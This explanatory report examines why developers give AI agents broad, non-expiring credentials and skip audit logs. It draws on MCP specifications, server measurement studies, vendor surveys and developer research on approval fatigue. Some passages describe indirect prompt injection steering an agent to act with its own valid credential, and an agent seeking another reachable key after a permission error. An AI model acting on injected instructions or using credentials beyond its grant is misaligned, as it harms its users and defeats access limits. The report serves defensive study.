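# Why developers of AI agents skip credential limits and audit logs

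## What an agent's credentials allow, and what scope, expiry and audit logs limit

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox, changing a code file or refunding a customer, and ordinary software carries them out. Many of these actions take place on systems that belong to someone else and require credentials. Credentials are secrets, such as keys, tokens and passwords, that a service accepts as proof that the caller may act. Developers often give an agent credentials that allow more and last longer than its task requires, and often keep no record that shows who did what.

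There are competing explanations for why developers skip credential limits and audit logs. Developers may put speed first or fail to notice the risk. The platforms they build on may make broad, long-lasting credentials the easiest to get. Access systems may suit agents poorly because engineers designed them for people and fixed programs. Or developers may benefit from skipping the limits because much of the loss falls on others. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what a credential lets an agent do and how much of that each limit removes.

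Who supplies the credential also matters. An agent builder, who develops an agent or its tools, decides which credentials the product will request. An agent user, such as a programmer using a coding agent, often lets it use their own. Security managers answer surveys about both groups but may not belong to either.

### One call from start to finish

An online shop might run a support agent that looks up a customer's order when the customer writes about a late parcel. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of such a system: one or more language models, a memory, a set of tools, and the outside environment that the tools read or change. A tool is a function that the software around the model can run, such as one that fetches the order.

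Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other systems. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data through the standard, and the client is the software around the model that connects to the server. The project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits when it released a new version of the standard in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

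The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page describes the sequence of a tool call. The client first requests a list of the server's tools, which gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it takes. Given this list and the customer's message, the model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, such as "get order" and an order number. At this point the model has only produced text, and nothing has happened outside the agent.

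The client now turns that text into a request and attaches the credential. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires every web request from the client to the server to carry an access token in a header, which is a labelled line at the top of the message. This requirement applies only to servers that use authorization, which the standard leaves optional. The model does not need to see the token.

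Before acting, the server checks the token. It must confirm that the issuer intended the token only for this server. It returns error 401 if the token is expired or invalid, and 403 if the token lacks the necessary permission. If the token passes, the server fetches the order, the client gives the result to the model, and the model chooses what to do next. A single conversation may repeat this loop dozens of times.

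The server checks that the token is valid and covers the action. It doesn't check whether the customer asked for this order or whether the model had a good reason to pick this tool. The Model Context Protocol project's published sample request contains the tool's name, its input, and the client program's name and version, but it doesn't name a person. The server can therefore get information about the person behind the call only from the token.

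### Why possession is enough

Most of the credentials that agents use are bearer credentials. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can, without having to prove anything further, such as control of a cryptographic key. Someone who copies the support agent's token out of a log file therefore gets the agent's access. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* warn that requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the server. A request also looks legitimate if the agent itself sends it for the wrong reason.

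A static key is a credential with no expiry date, so it stays valid until someone revokes (cancels) or replaces it. The developer copies it from a service's settings page into the agent's configuration, and the agent can then use the service. Before revoking the key, someone has to notice that something is wrong, work out which key is involved, and find every program that depends on it, because revoking it will stop them all from working at once.

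An access token is a credential that a service issues for a limited time and usually for named permissions. Programs usually get one through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to their account without sharing their password. The person approves a request, and an authorization server issues the token. The token has a scope, the set of actions and resources it permits, and an expiry, the time when it automatically stops working. Jones and Hardt require that a bearer token's lifetime be limited, and recommend an hour or less. Their sample reply from an authorization server gives the token a lifetime of 3,600 seconds.

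The same sample reply also contains a refresh token. The client sends it to the authorization server to get a new access token, so work can continue past the hour without another approval. Although the agent cannot look up an order with a refresh token, a stolen one can therefore be much more useful to a thief than a stolen access token. However, the client sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, whereas it sends the access token with every call. For programs that cannot securely store a secret of their own, such as many desktop applications, the Model Context Protocol rules require the authorization server to replace refresh tokens as the client uses them.

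### What each limit takes away

Suppose the conversation about the parcel lasts 20 minutes and the agent needs permission only to read orders. The shop's developer has instead given it a static key that the shop replaces once a year, with 12 permissions that include changing addresses, issuing refunds and deleting accounts. Multiplying the number of permissions by the hours they are valid gives 12 × 365 × 24, or 105,120 permission-hours, compared with one permission-hour for an access token that has one permission and expires after an hour.

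| Credential | Permissions | Valid for | Permission-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static key, all permissions | 12 | 1 year | 105,120 |
| Static key, reading orders only | 1 | 1 year | 8,760 |
| Access token, all permissions | 12 | 1 hour | 12 |
| Access token, reading orders only | 1 | 1 hour | 1 |
| What the conversation needs | 1 | 20 minutes | 0.33 |

The measure is crude because it gives reading an order the same weight as deleting an account, although reading an order exposes an address and deleting an account may be impossible to undo. It also weights all hours equally, although a thief may need only the first few minutes. An hour is ample time to delete every account in the shop, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the table that a short lifetime matters hundreds of times more than a narrow scope. If a refresh token lets the agent renew its one permission for 90 days, the figure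 in the fourth row becomes 2,160.

Scope limits what an agent can do, even when someone has manipulated the model. If a customer talks a support agent into issuing a refund but the agent's token allows only reading, the server rejects the request with a 403 error. An instruction that forbids refunds is a much weaker barrier. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that any guarantee based on a model's behaviour is statistical, so if a model correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time, attackers can look for the other 1%.

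Scope doesn't prevent misuse of the access it grants. Each service defines its own scopes, and permission to read orders may well mean permission to read every customer's orders. Narrowing the scope also doesn't make a credential expire, so a read-only key that leaks in March can still be used to read orders in November.

Expiry stops a credential from working indefinitely after someone steals it unnoticed or a developer forgets it when a project ends. But if a token is valid for an hour, expiry doesn't limit what a thief or a confused agent can do with it during that hour. Revocation can end access sooner, but only if someone notices the problem in time.

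An audit trail is a protected record from which a third party can establish who did what, when and on whose authority. It does not stop an action as it happens. Suppose the shop has deliberately given the agent permission to issue refunds, and 40 refunds go to the wrong people within an hour. All were within scope, and the token had not expired. The shop has to find out whether customers tricked the agent, an employee gave it a bad instruction, the model misread the orders, or someone else was using the token. It needs to know this to decide which credential to revoke, which refunds to reverse and who is responsible, and it cannot learn it from the token's scope or expiry. A debugging log, which developers keep to find faults, may help, but it is not guaranteed to be complete or unaltered.

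An audit log is less useful when several programs share the name it records. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses "principal" for the entity to which a system grants access, and therefore for the unit of accountability. It has a separate term for a principal that several individuals use. The nearest current equivalent is the service account, an account that belongs to software and that several programs often share. If the support agent, a nightly report and an old refund script all log in through one service account, the entry for a bad refund shows only that account, and an investigator can't tell from it which of the three programs issued the refund.

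Audit logs can also become less clear when one program calls another. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server sometimes needs to call another service, and a developer can save effort by having it forward the token it received from the client. MCP's *Security Best Practices* forbids this, partly because the second service's logs may then attribute the request to the wrong source. MCP's page on tools advises clients to log tool use for audit purposes but does not require it.

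None of these limits can replace another, but they do affect one another. A developer who skips scope also makes revocation harder and audit logs less informative, probably without meaning to. The Model Context Protocol guidance gives the example of a token with one all-purpose scope. A thief can use it on tools unrelated to the original task. Revoking it disrupts every workflow that relies on it, which is a reason to hesitate. Log entries made under "full access" don't show what the user meant to allow.

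### What an agent adds to ordinary automation

Companies were giving credentials to scheduled scripts long before language models. The rule for doing this safely is least privilege, an old design principle set out by Saltzer and Schroeder, under which a program should get only the permissions its task needs. A developer can apply it to a script by reading the code and listing the calls it makes. Christodorescu and colleagues draw a comparison with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of jobs, its developer picks permissions from a menu, and a reviewer can analyse the code to see whether the app needs them.

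An agent has no such code for the reviewer to read. Programmers largely fix the workflows of traditional software in advance, while an agent decides on its steps as it goes, and Kim and colleagues name this among the main differences between the two. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent that controls a web browser to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a site where programmers share code and track tasks). Under least privilege, the agent may open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but may touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. Nobody could have written either policy before the user typed the request.

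A developer who has to choose an agent's credential beforehand must guess how much scope it will need. If the scope is too narrow, the developer sees an error on the first day, but no message appears if it is too wide.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) offers a way to postpone the decision. A server can refuse a call with a 403 that names the missing scope, and the client can then request a new token that includes it, so an agent can start with very little access. But the protocol's rules also call for the client to request the scopes it already had, so that it does not lose them. The set of scopes therefore tends to grow over a long task. In the GitLab example, the agent would still have the right to comment when it handled the request for a summary.

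Second, agents read text from strangers and may act on it. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a web page or document and waits for an agent to retrieve it. The agent then makes the attacker's request with its own valid credential, and the service has no grounds to refuse. Filtering out every instruction that did not come from the user would remove much of what people want from agents, because text found during a task can also change the task in useful ways. As Christodorescu and colleagues observe, an agent that is summarizing issue 745 may find that it depends on another issue and sensibly decide to summarize both.

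Some of this outside text is included by design. MCP servers send tool descriptions that instruct the model on how to use the tools. Agent skills, which are packages of written instructions and code that extend what an agent can do, work the same way, and users can install skills written by strangers. Christodorescu and colleagues liken this to a web page that loads scripts from other sites. Browsers usually have an address for each script and limit what it can access, but the source of an instruction in an agent's context is hard to assess, and there is mostly no reliable way to limit what the instruction can affect.

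An agent can also hold credentials that nobody meant to give it. Under ambient authority, a program inherits all the access of the machine and user account on which it runs. A coding agent that can run commands on a programmer's laptop can usually open any file the programmer can, including configuration files that hold keys to unrelated services. Local Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers are in a similar position. Under the protocol's rules, they should take their credentials from the environment, the settings that an operating system passes to a program when it starts. Under its guidance, clients should warn users that these servers run with the client's own privileges. In their analysis of real attacks, Christodorescu and colleagues list a breach of least privilege in both a leak of secrets from the coding agent Devin and an attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

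Ordinary scripts also inherit their host's access, but a script uses the secrets its author named in the code, whereas an agent that gets a 403 error can look for another key. An agent's permission-hours should therefore include every credential it can reach. If the shop's developer issues the one-hour token but leaves the old static key in a file the support agent can open, the total is still 105,120 permission-hours.

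## How often the limits are missing

Calculating an agent's permission-hours requires a list of every credential the agent can reach, what each one permits and when it expires. Companies rarely publish this. Outsiders can see which kind of credential an MCP server accepts or asks for, and can find secrets that people have put online by mistake. Most other figures come from surveys by companies that sell credential security.

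A credential's type is only a rough guide to its limits. The number of static keys is close to the number of credentials without an expiry, but it is a poorer measure of how many lack a limited scope. Some services let developers create read-only static keys, and a developer who uses OAuth can still request every available permission. People outside a project can't see its audit logs.

### MCP servers on the public internet

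For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched FOFA and Shodan, which index internet-connected machines, for MCP servers that anyone can reach over the internet. They got 28,715 candidate addresses, sent each one MCP's opening message, and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one false positive.

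Of the 7,973 servers, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth and 2,312 (29.00%) used a static token or key. The other 3,233 (40.55%) required no credential, so anyone who found a server's address could run its tools.

That last figure probably overstates the danger. When Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which its owner had mistakenly put online without authentication. Any visitor could query more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many servers they checked, so readers can't estimate how many of the 3,233 are dangerous.

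Among the servers that require a credential, 49% use a static one. This is the best available estimate of how often expiry is missing when a client connects to a remote server, but the search engines miss servers behind firewalls and on private networks, where many companies would run their internal agents. The study also counted addresses, so one operator can appear many times. When the researchers examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, they discarded 387 as duplicates and 32 that required no authentication.

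OAuth does not guarantee safety either. The researchers could fully test 119 of those 1,118 servers, and all 119 had at least one flaw. On 114 of them, a stranger could register a program with any return address. If a victim then approved that program's request, the server would send the attacker a code to exchange for an access token. These 119 may be laxer than most, because the researchers had to exclude 316 servers that they couldn't get into due to strict company access controls. They also did not examine how much the tokens permitted or how long they lasted.

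*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a much higher figure, with 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacking OAuth. Padilla, an independent security researcher, gathered candidates from eleven sources in four runs between 15 and 24 July and confirmed 640 servers, each of which had to accept the opening message. Padilla kept servers that answered with an authentication error on the candidate list but did not test them. Padilla audited 414 of the 640 confirmed servers, as the rest had rejected every probe, replied in an unusable format or gone offline. According to the paper's ethics statement, testing covered only servers "with no authentication requirement".

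A server that enforces OAuth from the first message is therefore very unlikely to have been among the 414. The 91.8% figure results largely from this selection, so it can't serve as an estimate for MCP servers in general. Padilla acknowledges that the excluded servers may differ and that the size of the bias is unknown.

A server without OAuth may still require a static key when a client tries to run a tool, so the figure is also not the share of servers open to anyone, although Padilla's discussion treats it that way. Padilla did count the servers that required no credentials, but only in one of the four runs, and found 106 of 464 (23%). This is well below the 41% in the larger study, and it would be lower still if the denominator included servers that refused the opening message.

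Of the 464 open servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later, so many may be short-lived experiments. But the 640 confirmed servers advertised 687 tools for running operating-system commands without a credential. Padilla identified these mainly from the tools' names and descriptions, and one server can offer several such tools.

### What open-source servers ask for

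An MCP server often needs its own credential for the service behind it, such as a company's GitHub account. This credential is separate from the one the client shows to the server. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) examines which kind of service credential developers expect users to supply. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells credential security for agents.

One researcher collected 5,205 code repositories from GitHub and had a language model classify each one's README, the file that introduces a project and explains how to set it up. About 88% of servers required credentials. About 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, which a user creates to give programs access to their account, and 8.5% used OAuth. In another 26.4%, the README mentioned credentials but the model could not determine the type.

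The report's title refers to 5,200 servers, but about 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, which leaves roughly 3,600. The "unknown" group is a bigger problem because it is three times the size of the OAuth group, so OAuth's reported share of 8.5% may be far too low. If all of the unknowns used OAuth, its share would be 35%, still below the 53% for static credentials.

The sample also leans towards popular projects, because GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query and Skverer sorted them by users' stars. A README shows what kind of credential a server needs, but the user decides how much that credential allows, so two people can follow the same instructions and supply tokens with very different scopes.

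Developers don't always use static keys by choice. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, points out that some of the services people want to connect do not support OAuth, so many MCP tools have to ask for API keys. Astrix has a commercial interest in the result. It released a free tool for fetching keys from a vault alongside the research, and the same post promotes its paid product.

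### Why the OAuth shares do not form a trend

These counts don't reliably show how OAuth use changed over time. If they did, use would have risen from 8.5% in October 2025 to 30% in May 2026, then fallen to 8% in July.

| Count | What the researchers sampled | Whose credential | No credential | Static | OAuth | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer, 2025 | Popular GitHub repositories | The server's, for the service behind it | 12% | 53% | 8.5% | 26.4% |
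| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | Live servers in two search engines | The client's, for the server | 40.55% | 29.00% | 30.45% | – |
| Padilla, 2026 | Live servers that accepted the opening message | The client's, for the server | Not given for the audit | Not given for the audit | 8.2% | – |

The three studies cover populations that barely overlap, and the first row concerns a different credential from the other two. A note-taking server could use OAuth to check its clients and a never-expiring API key to fetch their notes. It would count as static in the first row and as OAuth in the second. Many of the repositories in the first row probably hold local servers, which run on the user's own computer and were not accessible to the other two studies.

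OAuth use may well have grown. The protocol's first version, from November 2024, had no authentication requirements for remote servers, and the March 2025 revision introduced OAuth. But someone would have to repeat the same count on the same population to show growth.

### Secrets in public files

Users typically connect an agent to an MCP server by filling in a configuration file, which often contains the server's credentials. Some then publish the file with the rest of their code. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, counted 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. When the company tested them, 2,117 (8.8%) worked.

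GitGuardian doesn't report how many configuration files it scanned, so a rate can't be calculated from its count. It found 28.65 million new secrets on public GitHub that year, about 1,200 times that count. The 2,117 is a minimum, because the company can check a secret only if it has built a test for the service that issued it. Many of the people who leaked these secrets were probably agent users, since connecting a finished agent to a server requires the same kind of file as building one.

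GitGuardian also compared code changes that named Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as co-author with changes by humans alone. The Claude Code rate peaked in August 2025 at 31 secrets per 1,000 changes, about 2.4 times the human rate. By December it had fallen to 13, roughly the same as for humans. GitGuardian's headline figure, that Claude Code changes leaked secrets 3.2% of the time over the whole year, is higher than even the August peak, so the two figures must have been counted differently. Changes made with Claude Code were also about twice as long for much of the year, so each had more code that could contain a secret.

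An attack on software developers shows how many credentials a coding agent might be able to reach. In the attack, known as Shai-Hulud 2, malicious code hidden in widely shared software packages searched each infected machine for credentials. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 unique credentials, at least 3,760 of which still worked. About 30% of the machines held more than 10 credentials, and 5% held more than 100. An agent with permission to run commands on such a machine could probably open many of the same files. However, 59% of the machines were automated build systems, so the figures don't describe a typical programmer's laptop.

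### What the vendor surveys add

Akeyless, which sells software that manages credentials for agents and other programs, worked with MRA Research to survey 400 IT and security leaders around the world. Its *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* reports that more than 80% of organizations say developers bypass identity and access management (IAM) controls, which determine who may use what. Half say this happens regularly.

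This result is weak evidence that developers are the problem. Akeyless reports the percentage without the survey question, and "bypass" could cover both a developer who once pasted a key into a script and a team that ignores the access system altogether. An organization with one offender counts the same as an organization with hundreds. The respondents were IT and security leaders, who may not know what developers do or why.

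Akeyless also reports that every organization surveyed used some form of persistent credential for its agents, while only 45% used any short-lived ones. Its persistent category includes OAuth tokens along with API keys, static secrets and service accounts. A category that broad will include almost everyone, and it groups OAuth tokens, which Astrix recommends, with the kind of credential Astrix warns about. The 45% is more informative, but a respondent whose agents use hourly OAuth tokens could reasonably have counted them as either persistent or short-lived. Only 44% of organizations said they knew where all their agents' credentials were stored, so the rest had incomplete information about how long those credentials last.

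1Password, which sells password managers and access controls for agents, published more of its method. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) describes an online survey, run from 26 May to 3 June 2026, of 1,000 full-time employees at US firms with at least 250 staff. Half worked in IT or security, and the other half were developers or engineers.

One question asked how people "typically handle secrets" in their daily work and let them choose several answers.

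| Answer | Developers | IT and security |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them in a dedicated secrets manager or vault | 57% | 64% |
| Write them directly into code, scripts or configuration files | 24% | 26% |
| Share them by Slack, email or another messaging tool | 20% | 27% |

Security staff reported the risky habits at least as often as developers did, which does not fit well with the idea that developers evade rules their security colleagues follow. But IT and security staff also chose more answers overall, an average of 3 compared with 2.5 for developers, so they may handle secrets in more places. The survey's headline finding that 71% of respondents use insecure methods is also hard to interpret. Most of these respondents, 64% of the whole sample, use secure methods too, and the question did not ask how many credentials they handle each way.

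Atwell reports that 40% of developers give agents persistent access, meaning access that nobody revokes when the task ends. Of all the survey results, this is the closest to the share of developers who skip expiry, and it comes from developers themselves. But it combines very different cases, such as a programmer who leaves a coding agent logged in between tasks and a builder who puts a permanent key into a customer-facing product.

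Another question asked which problems the respondent's company had experienced with non-human identities, which are accounts and keys that belong to any software, not just agents. The question set no time period. Of the respondents, 34% chose credentials "not rotated or left active longer than intended", and 35% chose difficulty tracking or auditing how credentials are used. The most common answer, at 38%, was disruption caused by credential problems such as expired or revoked credentials. A developer who sets an expiry date may therefore risk a disruption that colleagues would notice sooner than a forgotten key.

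These are also percentages of employees, even when the question is about companies, so two people at the same firm may have reported the same incident.

Both sponsors sell a remedy for the problem their survey describes, so they have a reason to choose broad categories and lead with the worst numbers. Respondents may understate the problem, because some won't admit to careless habits and others don't know about unregistered keys. The surveys are reasonable evidence that long-lived credentials are common in large firms, among security staff as well as developers, but their percentages depend too much on definitions to serve as measurements.

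### Credential lifetime and unused scope are barely measured

We could answer much of the question if we knew how long the credentials held by agents in private companies actually last and how much of their scope the agents never use. Existing research on agents addresses both only indirectly.

In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how long an agent's permissions remain usable after it stops needing them. They replayed 12 scripted workflows, such as storage and cloud operations, under different rules for granting access. When the agent received all the permissions for its task at the start, it scored an average of 26 on their measure of excess access. When it gained each permission on demand and then kept it, much as MCP's rules encourage, the score was 13. Giving the agent full access added about 91 capability-steps of permissions that the workflow never needed. A capability-step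 is roughly one permission held for one step. The method could work on real agents, but these results depend on workflows that the researchers designed.

*SkillScope* (2026) examined agent skills that strangers have published for others to install, and found that actions beyond what the skill's task requires were widespread. The largest group, 2,211 skills, was in a category called "tools", and most of the excess came from the written instructions rather than the code. This is evidence that agents are told to do more than their tasks require, which the credentials of the people who install the skills may or may not allow.

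According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent that connects to GitHub with one common type of personal access token can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write data, in every repository the user can access. The paper does not estimate how many agents hold such a token.

Ordinary software does no better where researchers have measured it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms, in which people's and programs' accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that run automatically when code changes) had more permissions than they needed. The 99.8% may include workflows with only a small excess.

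Credentials in ordinary software can also last for years. When GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that had worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 10 million websites that found 1,748 exposed credentials for services such as cloud and payment providers. Many had stayed exposed for months or years. Both samples include only credentials that had leaked, so they probably overstate how long a typical one lasts.

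These comparisons make it harder to blame the problem on agents alone. Developers were already giving scripts too much access for too long, and they may be treating agents the same way. To show that agents make things worse, a study would have to compare agents and scripts within the same companies. The services that issue credentials are in the best position to do this, since they can record when they issued each key, what it permits and which calls were made with it. They would have to be careful about treating an agent's unused permissions as unnecessary, because an agent that chooses its own steps may still need a permission it hasn't used in a year, while a script probably doesn't.

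## The case that developers put speed first or do not notice the risk

If developers treat agents the way they already treated scripts, the cause may be how developers work and have little to do with agents. They may know that a broad, permanent key is risky but accept the risk because the key saves time, or they may not think about the risk while they work.

The shop's developer could end up with the same static key by putting speed first or by not noticing the risk, and nobody inspecting the key afterwards could tell which. She might read the list of 12 permissions, see that the support agent needs only one, and tick them all so that she never has to come back. Or she might think only about getting the order lookup to work and use the first key that allows it.

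A colleague's warning should help distinguish a developer who didn't notice the risk from one who put speed first. If she hadn't thought about what the agent's key could access, the warning should lead her to narrow it. If she had already weighed the risk, she learns nothing new from the warning and will probably narrow the key only if that becomes quicker or if keeping it broad starts to have bad consequences for her.

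### Security as a secondary task

Both explanations are older than AI agents. Researchers describe security as a secondary task for programmers because it is rarely their main goal. Programmers may neglect it because it takes time from the main task or because they don't think of it.

Green and Smith argue in *Developers are Not the Enemy!* that security mechanisms are often too time-consuming, complicated and error-prone for the people who have to use them, and that security professionals should build tools that suit developers. On this view, a programmer who skips a security step may be reacting sensibly to a bad tool. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) studied the same problem in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*. They ran a controlled experiment with Python developers to compare the usability of different cryptographic libraries, which provide ready-made code for tasks such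 as encryption.

The evidence for inattention comes mainly from experiments on password storage. A website should store passwords in a scrambled form so that a thief who copies the database can't simply read them. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues studied how 20 computer science students handled this task. According to a later review in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), the students did not think the task called for a secure solution unless primed. Naiakshina's team then ran a field study with freelance developers, who also ignored security unless prompted.

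This is close to the reminder test, and it favours inattention as the explanation. If the participants had considered security and decided against it, a prompt should have made little difference. But an instruction from the person who set the task doesn't only remind participants about security, it also makes security part of the job.

The prompts did not make the developers competent, either. Students and freelancers both held misconceptions about secure storage, and the freelancers' misconceptions were more varied. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* reports that developers who stored passwords insecurely thought they were following best practice. So a developer can think about security, spend time on it and still get it wrong. Someone building an agent might make a similar mistake by putting a permanent, all-purpose key in a vault and assuming that is enough. The vault makes the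 key harder to steal, but it doesn't limit what the key can access or how long it works.

A reminder would probably also help less with agents than with passwords, because developers can't look up a well-known right answer for an agent's scope as they can for password storage.

### Coding-agent users who trade care for time

Programmers who use coding agents make security decisions all day, because many agents ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 of these programmers in August and September, recruiting mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform. They had received 583 submissions but removed duplicates, bots and people who had answered suspiciously fast.

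Of the 203 developers, 63% said they require approval or a warning before risky actions, 53% said they restrict the agent's access, and 20% said they log or audit its actions. These figures are self-reported, and "restricting access" could mean anything from issuing a narrow token to blocking one folder. Some coding agents record their own activity, so developers in the other 80% may have logs they have never opened.

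The survey also asked how often people approve seven types of action without close review. 64% often did so for at least one type, but the share was lower for each single type, ranging from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools.

Developers therefore seem to guard a credential itself more closely than how it is used. An agent that calls a connected tool often uses a credential it already has. If that credential is the shop's 12-permission key, such a call can delete an account.

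About 80% of respondents used agents to finish tasks faster, and half agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. They were knowingly choosing speed over care, though in approving code rather than in granting access.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report hearing the same about permissions. They interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skip the agent's explanation of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

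Someone other than the developer may be choosing to put speed first, because a developer with three hours to finish a task probably didn't set the deadline. One respondent in Wu and colleagues' study complained that agents created more work than they saved and that developers were under heavy pressure to use them anyway.

These users do not always put speed first. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, 62% said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never grant full administrator rights. They seem to reserve their attention for requests that look dangerous. Even a deliberate choice of speed over caution therefore depends on recognising which requests are dangerous.

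Respondents' answers about their own attention are somewhat inconsistent. About 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully, and 34% said they skim them. As in the vendor surveys, some respondents may be hiding careless habits.

### Awareness did not go with more care

Wu and colleagues found that respondents who knew of problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of the 147 who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 103 (70%) often did this for some type of action, compared with 20 of the 46 (43%) who knew of none. This is evidence against the idea that developers approve too much because they haven't noticed the danger, since those who knew of problems should then have been more careful.

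The odds of lax approval were about three times as high among those who knew (103 to 44) as among those who did not (20 to 26). Heavy use might explain the difference, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. But adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, and for the recruitment channel, lowered the odds ratio only slightly, to 2.76 (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). The data therefore support the direction of the difference much better than its size, as expected with only 46 people in one group.

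This association does not show that knowledge makes developers careless. The survey took place at a single point in time, so the cause could run the other way. People who approve freely may see more things go wrong and become aware of incidents that way. Some respondents may also tick more boxes than others, which would raise both measures. The association remained after Wu and colleagues removed the 12 people who gave the same answer for all seven action types, but this check catches only the most extreme cases.

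Experienced users may instead protect themselves in other ways. In the survey, 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when necessary. Someone who watches closely can approve actions quickly without much risk, at least when a mistake is reversible. Approving a familiar, low-risk command without much thought may also be reasonable. Users can also approve some actions in advance through settings that the survey didn't cover.

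Wu and colleagues also found no significant association between concern and safeguards in 80 comparisons, each pairing a type of concern with a safeguard. Of the respondents, 68% were very or extremely concerned about leaking secrets and 64% about agents having excessive permissions. Concern was associated with some privacy habits, such as removing sensitive details before writing a prompt. Removing details takes a few seconds and the user controls it completely, whereas restricting an agent's access can stop the agent from working.

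Sixty-five respondents worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They have at least as much reason as anyone to know the risks, yet they also reported more approval without close review than the other respondents for six of the seven action types.

These results are strong evidence against the simplest version of the inattention claim, that developers would act differently if someone told them about the danger. They fit better with developers who know the risk and accept it, or who know it in general but don't think of it when a particular request appears. One interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues did become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, while another stopped caring as the requests became familiar.

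Another result from Wu and colleagues suggests that what people check depends on what they can see. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not significantly more careful about actions, as 61% of them often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else. But developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in the code, were more careful with four of the seven action types, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. A diff usually doesn't show a credential's scope, because the line of code that loads a key looks the same whether the key carries one permission or 12.

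### Approval fatigue

When a tool asks for permission too often, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue. As evidence, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts. Auto mode, introduced in March in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), hands most of these decisions to a second AI model that checks each action. By August the acceptance rate had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

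A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 3 prompts in 100 deserve a refusal, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes and only 3% of its permission requests. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because people may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different feature.

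The company also tested attention directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

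The fall from 17% to 5% is what we would expect from fatigue, although testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been approving them faster from the start. But fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Either they didn't recognise the danger or they didn't care, and they had some reason not to care because they were working in a test environment with none of their own code, data or credentials at risk. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with its own product, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

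Salerno and colleagues provide some independent support. In their survey, 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21% said they approve by default. One interviewee who reads each request before deciding called it exhausting.

Fatigue combines putting speed first with not noticing the risk. A user may first decide that most requests aren't worth the time, then, after a few hundred, fail to notice one that matters.

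Approval prompts interrupt someone in the middle of a task, each for a single action, and may appear dozens of times a day. A developer, however, typically issues a credential only once, while setting up the agent, so repetition can't wear them down. That credential covers every later action within its scope. The shop's support agent also answers customers without asking its developer to approve each call. Approval fatigue therefore explains little about why the developer chose a static key, although a broad key does make a careless approval more dangerous.

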